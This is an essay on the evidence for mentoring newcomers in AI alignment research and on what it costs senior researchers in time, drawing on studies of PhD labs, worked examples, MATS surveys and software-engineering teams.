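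PhD students were more likely to improve steadily if the postdocs in their lab took an active part in lab discussions. The odds ratio was 4.2 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 11.1). Feldon and colleagues describe such students as about four times as likely to improve, but that confuses odds with probabilities. For example, if 25% of students without active postdocs improve steadily, their odds are 1 to 3. Multiplying those odds by 4.2 gives 1.4, which is a probability of 58%, or a little over twice the original 25%.

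Nothing the supervisors did predicted improvement, including the amount of mentoring students reported. One possible explanation is that postdocs are in the lab every day and can answer a question when it comes up. Nearly half of the 82 students the team interviewed described postdocs as valued mentors or teachers, most often because they gave hands-on instruction. But labs with talkative postdocs may also have better students or more money. The team also tested many possible predictors, and some would have looked important by chance. If every supervisor does a similar amount of mentoring, a study like this can't detect its effect.

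One of the few other significant predictors was whether the senior students in a lab engaged with the research literature. If they did, students in that lab were more likely to move up a skill level, or stay at the top one, between their second and third years. The odds ratio was 3.9, with a very wide interval (1.1 to 13.9). If the effect is real, it suggests that reading helps more when someone experienced nearby is also reading, so learning from papers and learning from people are partly complementary.

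The postdocs' role is encouraging for teams whose most senior people are busy, and it fits Nanda's view that recent joiners often make good mentors. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) compared the PhD and postdoctoral supervisors of 18,856 biomedical researchers and found that the postdoctoral supervisors contributed more to the researchers' success. That could be because later mentors teach more, or because the best ones can already see which young researchers will succeed.

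Ma and colleagues looked at much longer careers, using records of 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics going back to 1960. They matched mentors into groups of six with similar citations, publications, numbers of students and other measures. In each group, only one mentor later won a scientific prize. They then compared the students each mentor had trained before the prize. If the mentors looked equally good at the time, they should have attracted equally good students, and any later difference might be due to what the future prizewinner taught.

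Students of future prizewinners were about five times as likely to win prizes themselves. After Ma and colleagues adjusted for other differences, the figure fell to 2.1 times, and these students were 1.4 times as likely to join America's National Academy of Sciences. The matching used only information recorded in a database. A student who has worked in a lab for a summer may know which of several professors with similar records has the best ideas, so the best students may still have chosen the best mentors.

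For their first ten years or so, these students averaged 28 citations a year, compared with 37 for the other mentors' students, and overtook them only later. Anyone who had judged the mentors by their students' early papers would have picked the wrong ones. Fellowships have only early papers to go on, so they risk making the same mistake.

Students also did best when they and their mentor worked on different topics and wrote few papers together. The log odds of winning a prize were 1.5 lower for students who wrote all their papers with their mentor than for those who wrote none with them, which means their odds were about a fifth as high (*e*^−1.5 ≈ 0.22). Perhaps independence makes people successful, or perhaps people with good ideas of their own tend to move away from their mentor's work. Either way, the finding doesn't support judging Hana's progress by how closely she agrees with her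 mentor.

*Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) best addresses the selection problem, because the students in the study lost their teachers for reasons unrelated to their own talent. In 1933 and 1934 the Nazi government dismissed about 18% of Germany's mathematics professors, including some of the most eminent in the country (Times Higher Education, *A lesson from history*, 2010). Waldinger used the dismissals to estimate how the quality of a department's professors affects its PhD students. An increase of one standard deviation in that quality made a student 13 percentage points more likely to publish the dissertation in a top journal and 10 points more likely to become a full professor. Students of highly cited professors suffered most from losing them.

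This is strong evidence that good senior researchers help newcomers, but weaker evidence about how they do it. A student who lost a famous supervisor also lost his recommendation and contacts, in the middle of a dissertation. *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger's companion study, found that the quality of colleagues in the same department didn't affect professors' productivity. It suggests that young researchers depend more on their department because they don't yet have a professional network elsewhere. If so, part of what they get from senior colleagues is introductions, which reading can't replace but which don't directly improve judgment.

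All of these researchers had supervisors. The studies compare better mentors with worse ones, or more contact with less, and none includes a group who learned to do research from books.

*Biomedical doctoral students' research practices when facing dilemmas* describes two randomised trials that tested a narrower question, whether a senior colleague's attitude changes what students choose. PhD students read short stories about a researcher tempted by a practice that makes results less trustworthy but isn't fraud. When the supervisor in the story didn't object, 40% chose the bad practice, compared with 29% in the control group. That gap could be due to chance, and a postdoc's example made almost no difference. The trials provide little evidence about apprenticeship, because reading a story is a weak substitute for seeing a mentor every week.

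### The case for worked examples

The most serious argument against learning by doing research comes from education research. In *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work* (2006), Kirschner, Sweller and Clark argue that novices learn more from seeing how to solve a problem than from trying to solve it without help. People can hold only a few new things in mind at once. A novice uses most of that capacity searching for a solution, so even if she finds one, she may not notice what kind of problem it was or why the solution worked. A worked example shows her the problem and every step of the solution, so she can think about why it works.

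Suppose Hana has trained a classifier to read a conversation's topic from a model's activations, and wants to know whether its success means anything. Working alone, she might try thirty things in two days and stumble on a comparison with a neighbouring position without quite seeing why it was informative. She could learn the same lesson in ten minutes from a page that explains the problem, two controls that don't solve it and one that does, and read a dozen such pages in the time she saved.

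Sweller and Cooper found in 1985 that students who studied worked algebra problems later solved similar ones faster and with fewer mistakes than students who had practised solving them. The advantage didn't extend to problems with a different structure, which is a concern because the next problem in research usually has a different structure. But Nievelstein and colleagues (2013), in *The worked example and expertise reversal effect in less structured tasks*, found that law students also learned to reason about cases better from worked examples. Legal reasoning has no formula, so it is closer to research judgment than algebra is.

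*The Equivalence of Learning Paths in Early Science Instruction* (Klahr and Nigam, 2004) compared two ways of teaching children to design experiments. Some children were shown good and bad experiments with balls and ramps and told what was wrong with the bad ones, while others explored the same equipment by themselves. Far more of the first group learned to change only one thing at a time. But *Direct Instruction vs. Discovery* (Dean and Kuhn, 2007) followed children for longer and found that the lesson alone didn't produce lasting skill, while repeated practice over many weeks did, with or without the lesson.

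Kirschner and colleagues add that practising a profession isn't the same as learning to practise it. Experienced alignment researchers learn from open-ended projects, but that doesn't mean Hana should start with one.

They accept that the advantage of worked examples fades as people learn more, and can eventually reverse. Someone who already knows the steps gains little from reading them, and would be better off solving the problem. (The law students were an exception, since the advanced ones benefited too.)

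Several replies appeared in 2007. In *Scaffolding and Achievement in Problem-Based and Inquiry Learning*, Hmelo-Silver, Duncan and Chinn objected that good teaching through problems is not minimally guided, because the teacher chooses the problem, asks questions, gives hints and sometimes explains things directly. Schmidt and colleagues argued that this support keeps the load on memory manageable. Kuhn thought the dispute paid too little attention to what students were supposed to learn, because explaining a known procedure is different from teaching somebody to investigate.

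Sweller, Kirschner and Clark answered that if some guidance helps, their opponents needed controlled experiments to show why withholding the rest would help more. Alfieri, Brooks and colleagues partly met this fair challenge in *Does Discovery-Based Instruction Enhance Learning?* (2011), which combined the results of many such comparisons. Explicit teaching beat unassisted discovery, but discovery with support, such as feedback or prompts to explain one's reasoning, beat other forms of teaching.

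Unassisted discovery closely resembles the unguided projects in the imaginary trial, and supported discovery resembles the mentored ones. So the worked-example research is a good argument against handing Hana a vague question and coming back in three months. It is a much weaker argument against a mentor who supplies the question and some working code, thinks aloud while he reads a graph, and gradually stops helping. His thinking aloud is a worked example, and he should stop at roughly the point where worked examples lose their advantage. Replication is also fairly similar to supported discovery, because the paper supplies a question and a method that has already worked.

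The argument does apply to people who are mentors only in name. In winter 2023–24, one MATS fellow wrote that their mentor knew what the project was at a high level but wasn't otherwise involved. On the evidence above, a fellow in that position may learn less than they would from a good set of examples.

Ordinary papers don't provide that set of examples, because they mostly leave out the failures and the reasons for each choice. A fair test of reading would use records of, say, fifty real decisions, each listing the results available at the time, the options, what the researcher chose and how it turned out. Hana and her mentor already write lists like this after pairing. If a few teams pooled theirs, newcomers could study hundreds of decisions without taking up any mentor's time. This would be a much stronger alternative to mentoring than a reading list is.

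### Which claims have the most support

The claim that mentors make newcomers faster and more competent at doing research has the best support. In the sales experiments, a few short conversations produced gains that lasted for months, and the second experiment found gains beyond those from lectures and examples. Junior programmers also got more tasks right when they worked in pairs. Much of what makes a researcher fast is the same kind of practical knowledge, such as which tool to use or what a familiar error message means, and a mentor can supply it when Hana needs it. A language model can supply much of it too, so mentors' advantage here has probably shrunk since 2019.

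Some evidence suggests that senior colleagues help newcomers make better tactical decisions, such as which control to run or whether a result supports a claim. Feldon and colleagues had blind raters score almost exactly these skills, and found that the skills grew faster in labs where postdocs joined in the discussion. But this is a correlation, and the link is stronger for postdocs and senior students than for supervisors. Research on supported discovery makes a causal effect more plausible, though much of it concerns schoolchildren and simpler tasks. Reading could well be as effective if newcomers had enough worked examples of such decisions to study.

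The claim that mentors teach people to choose better problems has the least support, although it would best justify months of a senior researcher's time. Waldinger's results and those of Ma and colleagues show that students of better scientists had better careers. This is consistent with the claim, but equally consistent with good mentors passing on technique, confidence or contacts. No study here measured anyone's choice of problems before and after mentoring. The claim would be hard to test even in a proper trial, because nobody has a quick and reliable way to tell which problems were worth choosing.

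## What it costs senior staff

There is little evidence that mentoring improves a newcomer's choice of problems, so a team should know how much of its senior researchers' time mentoring takes. Mentors scope projects, hold meetings, pair with newcomers, review their work and answer questions that interrupt other tasks, which leaves less time for their own research.

### Twelve weeks with one newcomer

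Here is an illustrative account of what Hana might cost her mentor over twelve weeks.

| Activity | What it includes | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scoping | Writing briefs and working out which questions are small enough | 6 |
| Meetings | A scheduled hour each week, plus about an hour of shorter calls | 24 |
| Review | Two hours a week reading results, raw outputs, code and drafts | 24 |
| Pairing | Four sessions of four hours | 16 |
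| Total | | 70 |

Seventy hours over twelve weeks is nearly six hours a week, or about 15% of a 40-hour week. The apprenticeship's weekly meeting takes only one of those hours, and the rest goes to other work.

Many fellows get less than this. Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) say mentors in the summer 2023 MATS programme often had only one or two hours a week to discuss the technical side of a fellow's research. The following winter, fellows reported that their mentors spent a median of two hours a week communicating with them, and an average of three.

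The account leaves out interruptions. If Hana asks two questions a day and each takes her mentor ten minutes, including the time he needs to get back to his work, that adds 20 hours over 60 working days. The total is then 90 hours, or 19% of his time.

The 70 or 90 hours already include the time he would have spent on research, so adding that time separately would count it twice. But the loss to his research is real. When MATS asked its mentors that winter what they would give up to take on another fellow, 95% said progress on their own projects.

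With three newcomers on separate projects, the 70 hours become 210, or 44% of the mentor's time, not counting interruptions. He also has a team to run, papers to read and perhaps a manager to report to, so he could easily end up doing no research himself. This would gradually make him a worse mentor, since his judgment about experiments comes partly from running them.

### How long a newcomer takes to repay the time

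Suppose that after the twelve weeks Hana saves her mentor five hours a week by running and interpreting experiments he would otherwise have done himself. After 14 weeks of this, about six months after she started, she has made up the 70 hours he spent mentoring her.

Some newcomers leave at the end of the twelve weeks and repay nothing. The ones who stay then have to make up for them.

| Share who stay | Mentor's hours for each one who stays | Weeks to repay |
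| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 70 | 14 |
| Three in four | 93 | 19 |
| Half | 140 | 28 |
| One in three | 210 | 42 |
| One in four | 280 | 56 |

These are averages over many newcomers. A mentor who trains only one person either gets his time back in 14 weeks or never does.

According to MATS, about 75% of its fellows continue into an extension of six to twelve months. If each of them saved their mentor five hours a week, then within six months mentors would have saved more time than they spent. But these fellows are supposed to pursue their own research with a lot of autonomy, which doesn't necessarily save their mentors any work.

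The five hours also have to be a net saving. If Hana does five hours a week of work that her mentor would have done, but he still meets her for an hour and spends half an hour reading her results, he saves three and a half hours a week, and it takes 20 weeks to make up the time he spent training her. Nobody seems to have measured how much time a trained newcomer saves in alignment research, and the saving could be negative for a while if she takes on harder problems that need more discussion.

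### Engineers who sat near their teammates

The best measurements of this trade-off come from software engineering. In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026) studied engineers at a large American online retailer from 2019 to 2024. Some teams sat together in one building, while others were split between two buildings about ten minutes' walk apart. When the offices closed in 2020, everyone was equally far from their teammates, so any difference that sitting together had caused between the two kinds of team should have shrunk.

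Engineers at the firm must have colleagues review their code before it goes live. The researchers counted 174,014 review comments on the work of 1,055 engineers. While the offices were open, engineers who sat with their whole team got 23.9% more comments on each piece of code. (In an earlier version of the paper, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2023) put this gap at 22%.) Losing that proximity cut their feedback by 18.3%, or about one and a half comments per piece of code. Younger engineers and those new to the firm lost the most feedback.

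Senior engineers who gave the extra feedback wrote less code themselves. Those who sat with their teams made 0.76 fewer changes a month to the firm's main codebase than seniors on split teams. A typical engineer made about two changes a month. The gap disappeared after the offices closed. Junior engineers wrote about as much code on either kind of team.

The pattern returned when the firm called people back to the office three days a week. Engineers whose teams sat together wrote 11.7% fewer pieces of code a month than those with distant teammates, and the more experienced engineers accounted for the difference. The code got better, mainly among new engineers, who were 2.7 percentage points less likely to introduce a serious bug if their teams sat together. That is a big difference, since such bugs occurred in only 3.5% of all changes.

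Some of the improvement remained during the closures, when everyone was getting similar amounts of feedback. Engineers who had previously sat with their teams still wrote code with fewer bugs, and juniors from those teams also wrote more code. This is what you'd expect if they had learned something and weren't just relying on colleagues to catch their mistakes.

The firm didn't assign people to teams at random. But comments from engineers on other teams, whose distance from both groups had changed similarly, showed no such gap, which makes it less likely that the teams sitting together simply had work that needed more comments. Mentoring may not have caused the whole drop in the senior engineers' output, because people who sit together also chat, and open-plan offices are noisy. In the analysis of the return to the office, "experienced" meant only more than sixteen months at the firm.

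Engineers who sat with their teams asked 48% more follow-up questions, and about half of the extra feedback came from follow-up exchanges after the first review. If Hana's mentor works from home, he'll probably get more done, partly because Hana will stop asking him things. When Emanuel and colleagues presented their results at the firm, one senior engineer called them "a punch in the gut" because she had suspected that she was more productive at home only because she was mentoring less.

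### Supervision as a limit on hiring

If each newcomer takes 15% of a mentor's time, a team can run out of mentors long before it runs out of money. MATS Research heard this often in late 2025, when it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people that AI safety organisations need. Even teams with funding were held back by a shortage of senior people who could supervise. (At some larger organisations, the obstacle was bureaucratic limits on headcount instead.)

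Teams short of supervisors choose people who need very little supervision. They can't risk a mistake, so they rely heavily on having worked with a candidate or on a strong recommendation from someone they trust. This is sensible for each team, but it makes the shortage worse in the long run, because the newcomers they turn away would have been the next supervisors.

Some interviewees thought the usual three-month project was too short to distinguish a researcher who can work independently from one who does well only under close supervision. Other organisations wanted four-week work trials, which would let them try four or five times as many people but get less research out of each. The two lengths serve different purposes. Four weeks may be enough to see whether a candidate writes good code and gets on with the team, but is unlikely to show how they respond when a project fails in its second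 month.

Four-week trials might also save less of a mentor's time than they seem to. By the figures above, a trial takes about 27 hours, made up of six hours of scoping and a third of the other hours a twelve-week project takes. A mentor with 210 hours could supervise three people for twelve weeks or seven for four weeks, which is a little over twice as many. To supervise four or five times as many, he would have to reuse one project for everybody or spend less time on each person.

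Trials help more if they let the mentor stop early. Suppose half of newcomers won't stay. If he finds out only after twelve weeks, he spends 140 hours for each one who does. If he could tell after four weeks, he'd spend about 97, and a newcomer who stays would make up for those hours in just under 20 weeks instead of 28.

Interviewees also wanted fellows to leave with a standard evaluation from their mentor, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. They considered ordinary academic references nearly useless because professors describe all their students as brilliant. An evaluation takes perhaps an hour to write and could save another team weeks of supervision. However, MATS mentors' scores for different skills mostly reflected a single overall impression, so four separate scores may be little more informative than one. Asking mentors for an example of each skill would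 probably help.

MATS Research describes its report as "a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study", and doesn't say how many people held each view. MATS also runs a programme that supplies trained newcomers, so it benefits if people conclude that teams need them. Still, the interviewees' main complaint is consistent with the arithmetic and with what mentors say they give up.

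### Does AI move the work from teaching to checking?

Hana can now ask a language model many of the questions she would once have taken to her mentor, such as why her code has run out of memory, which should reduce interruptions. But an AI agent also lets her produce far more work, and someone has to check that it is right. The people MATS Research interviewed said that junior engineers often accept AI-written code uncritically and build tangled programs that someone else has to rewrite, while senior engineers notice the bad design and correct it.

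*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company where AI tools spread quickly. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) each engineer completed. The company roughly reached the target ten months later. By then the total number of pull requests had tripled, but the number of reviewers had grown only by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many.

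The typical reviewer approved about twice as many pull requests without comment as before but still commented on about three a month, so the amount of careful checking didn't double. The share of pull requests that got a human comment fell from 39% to 21%, while the share covered by automated AI reviews eventually rose from about 19% to 84%.

The company saw no sudden drop in quality. It didn't have to undo changes more often, and engineers didn't make unusually many bug fixes after AI-written changes. But these measures miss many defects, and He and colleagues warn that they can't rule out harm to quality. They also studied only one company, with unlimited budgets for AI tools.

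An earlier study, *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025), looked at open-source projects owned by Microsoft after the 2021 preview of GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code. It compared projects in languages that Copilot officially supported with projects in other languages. Where Copilot was supported, less active contributors submitted more code, while core developers reviewed 6.5% more and made 19% fewer changes of their own.

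A 6.5% rise in reviewing seems too small to explain a 19% fall in writing, unless each review also got much harder. Some core developers may have had less to write because others were writing more of the code. The Copilot of 2021 was also a much weaker tool than today's agents. This is suggestive evidence that AI pushes senior people towards checking, but it doesn't measure how far.

If an agent doubles the amount of work Hana brings her mentor and he checks it all as carefully as before, his review time rises from 24 hours to 48. That brings his total for the twelve weeks to 94 hours, or 20% of his time. If he keeps to 24 hours of review, he can spend only half as long on each piece. Hana also learns from his comments, so she would learn less if he did this, but it's tempting because it has no noticeable downside for him.

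A better option is for Hana to do the first round of checking herself and bring him only one or two results a week, with her reasons for trusting each one and the raw outputs. He can then examine those results properly. This works only if she can recognise a bad result, which she'll learn to do partly by doing some of the work by hand.

AI also changes how much time Hana can save her mentor. Five hours a week was a reasonable guess when he would otherwise have run the experiments himself. He can now give many well-specified experiments to an agent, so Hana saves him almost no time if she only passes his instructions to the same agent. She does save him time if she can choose the next experiment and catch the agent's mistakes. Some organisations that MATS Research interviewed expect that within two to five years they will need fewer junior people for technical execution and more people with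 good research judgment. If they are right, it will take longer for a newcomer to save a mentor as much time as the training took, but successful training will be worth more.

### What mentors get in return

Mentoring has benefits besides saving time. When MATS surveyed its mentors in winter 2023–24, they most often reported helping new researchers, gaining mentoring experience, advancing AI safety in general and advancing their own projects.

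Some mentors got research done that they wouldn't have had time to do themselves. One said a project on benchmarks for interpretability would not have happened otherwise. But far fewer mentors said the programme had advanced their own research agenda than had expected it to. MATS thought first-time mentors had hoped for more than anyone could do in ten weeks. That fits the account above, in which a mentor is still 70 hours behind after twelve weeks.

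Mentors also get practice at managing people. On average, they estimated that the programme had improved their mentoring by 18%, though it is hard to know what that figure means. One mentor said the winter had sped up their development as a mentor by three to six months, and that they now felt able to take two or three interns the next summer instead of one or two. This mentor considered the experience more important than the research that came out of it.

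The third benefit is knowing whom to hire. After twelve weeks, Hana's mentor has seen how she handles bugs, disagreements and a disappointing result, which he'd struggle to learn from an interview. One MATS mentor reported that an earlier fellow had been hired to work on their agenda. If teams trust direct experience of working with someone more than any other evidence, a mentor who has supervised ten fellows has an advantage in hiring, even if most of them go elsewhere.

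These benefits were enough for most mentors to be glad they had taken part. On average, they rated their likelihood of recommending MATS at 8.2 out of 10. But they had all volunteered, so we can't infer from their answers how a senior researcher would feel if a manager assigned them three newcomers.

### Ways to spend less time

The table applies four changes, one at a time, to a mentor with three newcomers. Most of the hours are guesses based on the account above, but the figure for research managers comes from a survey.

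| Change | What happens | Mentor's hours in twelve weeks | Share of his time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | He does everything with each newcomer separately | 210 | 44% |
| Research manager | A manager meets each newcomer every week | 206 | 43% |
| Group meetings | The three newcomers share one of their two weekly hours | 186 | 39% |
| Newcomers in pairs | They pair with each other in three of every four sessions | 174 | 36% |
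| Mid-level mentor | A less senior colleague does all the pairing and half the review | 126 | 26% |

Research managers save mentors little time. In the winter 2023–24 survey, the median mentor reported gaining four productive hours over the ten-week programme from having one. Yet the median mentor would have wanted a $3,000 grant to give the manager up, so mentors seem to have valued managers mainly for something other than the time saved.

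One explanation is that managers mostly give support that mentors wouldn't otherwise have given. When MATS asked mentors whether they would have spent the extra time themselves, 57% said probably not. The median fellow gained ten productive hours, more than twice as many as the median mentor.

When MATS tried the role with Perez's fellows in autumn 2023, Perez said the manager's weekly notes supplied "almost all of the value" of his own individual check-ins. If that's typical, a mentor could save more than four hours, but only if he cancels some of his check-ins.

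Group meetings work well for anything the mentor would otherwise explain three times. In Nanda's training phase that winter, 30 people attended remote sessions in which he lectured and did research live. Ten went on to the main programme, so he could teach the other 20 a good deal without supervising them for months. But newcomers are less likely to admit confusion in front of each other, and a group meeting leaves less time for each person's decisions. One MATS mentor switched back from group to individual meetings after a research manager passed on fellows' complaints. One hour of each is a reasonable compromise.

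Newcomers can also do more without their mentor. MATS says that fellows on some projects in the stream mentored by Anthropic's researchers hold daily stand-ups by themselves. Experiments with programmers suggest that two juniors working together make fewer mistakes, although they use about twice as many working hours. That is worthwhile for the team if senior time is scarcer than junior time. But both newcomers may share a misunderstanding and become more confident in it, so the mentor should still join occasional sessions.

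Using a mid-level mentor saves senior staff the most time, but in the example that colleague takes on 84 hours, or about 18% of their own twelve weeks. This makes sense if their time is less scarce than the senior mentor's and they want the practice. It may suit the newcomer too, since recent joiners often make good mentors. The senior mentor should keep the decisions that need long experience, such as whether a problem is worth another two months.

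If he combines group meetings with help from a mid-level colleague, three newcomers take 102 hours, or 21% of his time, which isn't much more than one newcomer takes when he has no help.

MATS has grown mostly by finding more mentors. In summer 2023 it had 60 fellows and 15 mentors, or four fellows per mentor. For summer 2026 it planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors, or 1.2 per mentor. Some of those mentors share projects, so each fellow gets less attention than that ratio implies, but the drop still suggests that there is no easy way for one person to supervise many more newcomers.

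### When a trained newcomer leaves

Suppose Hana finishes her twelve weeks, works for another eight and then takes a job with a different alignment team. Her work has given back 40 of the 70 hours her mentor spent on her, so the mentor has lost 30 hours of research. Her new employer gets someone who already knows how to design a control and drop a failing idea, without spending those hours. Hana probably gains the most, through years of better work and better pay.

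While the retailer's offices were closed, 1.2% of the engineers who had sat with their teams left for a better job each month, compared with 0.9% of similar engineers from split teams. By the end of the closures, almost a quarter of the first group and a sixth of the second had left for better jobs. The difference was largest among younger engineers. The feedback they received had probably taught them skills that are useful at any firm. The retailer's senior engineers had spent time on that training, and other firms got much of the benefit.

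Emanuel and colleagues connect this to a problem that the economist Gary Becker analysed in 1964. An employer that can't keep the full return on general training has too little reason to provide it, and may prefer to hire people trained elsewhere. When the retailer's offices were closed and juniors were harder to teach, fewer than a third of its new engineers were under 29, compared with over half when the offices were open. Alignment teams that hire only people who need little supervision are doing much the same, and if every team does it, nobody will train new researchers.

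Newcomers can pay for part of their training by accepting less money while they learn. MATS cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour for winter 2023–24, after alumni said they would have accepted $13.50 on average. The savings funded about 18 more fellows rather than going to the mentors, who had more people to supervise as a result.

Mentors' time may be a larger expense than the stipend. At $30 an hour, a stipend for twelve full-time weeks comes to $14,400. Seventy hours of a mentor's time cost more than that if each hour is worth over $206. Mentors who gained time from having a research manager valued each extra hour at $690 on average, which is probably too high because they valued the managers for other reasons too. But even at half that rate, the seventy hours would be worth about $24,000, and they don't appear in the programme's budget.

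If Hana moves to another alignment team, the field loses little because she keeps using what she learned. Funders who care about the whole field therefore have a good reason to pay for mentors' time as well as newcomers' stipends. Her mentor may still lose out, since his next performance review may count his papers and not hers. His employer can at least lower the amount of research it expects from him by about 15% for each newcomer he trains. Paying him for each comment or meeting would be a mistake. The retailer offered no such incentives because engineers could too easily have earned them by writing superficial comments.
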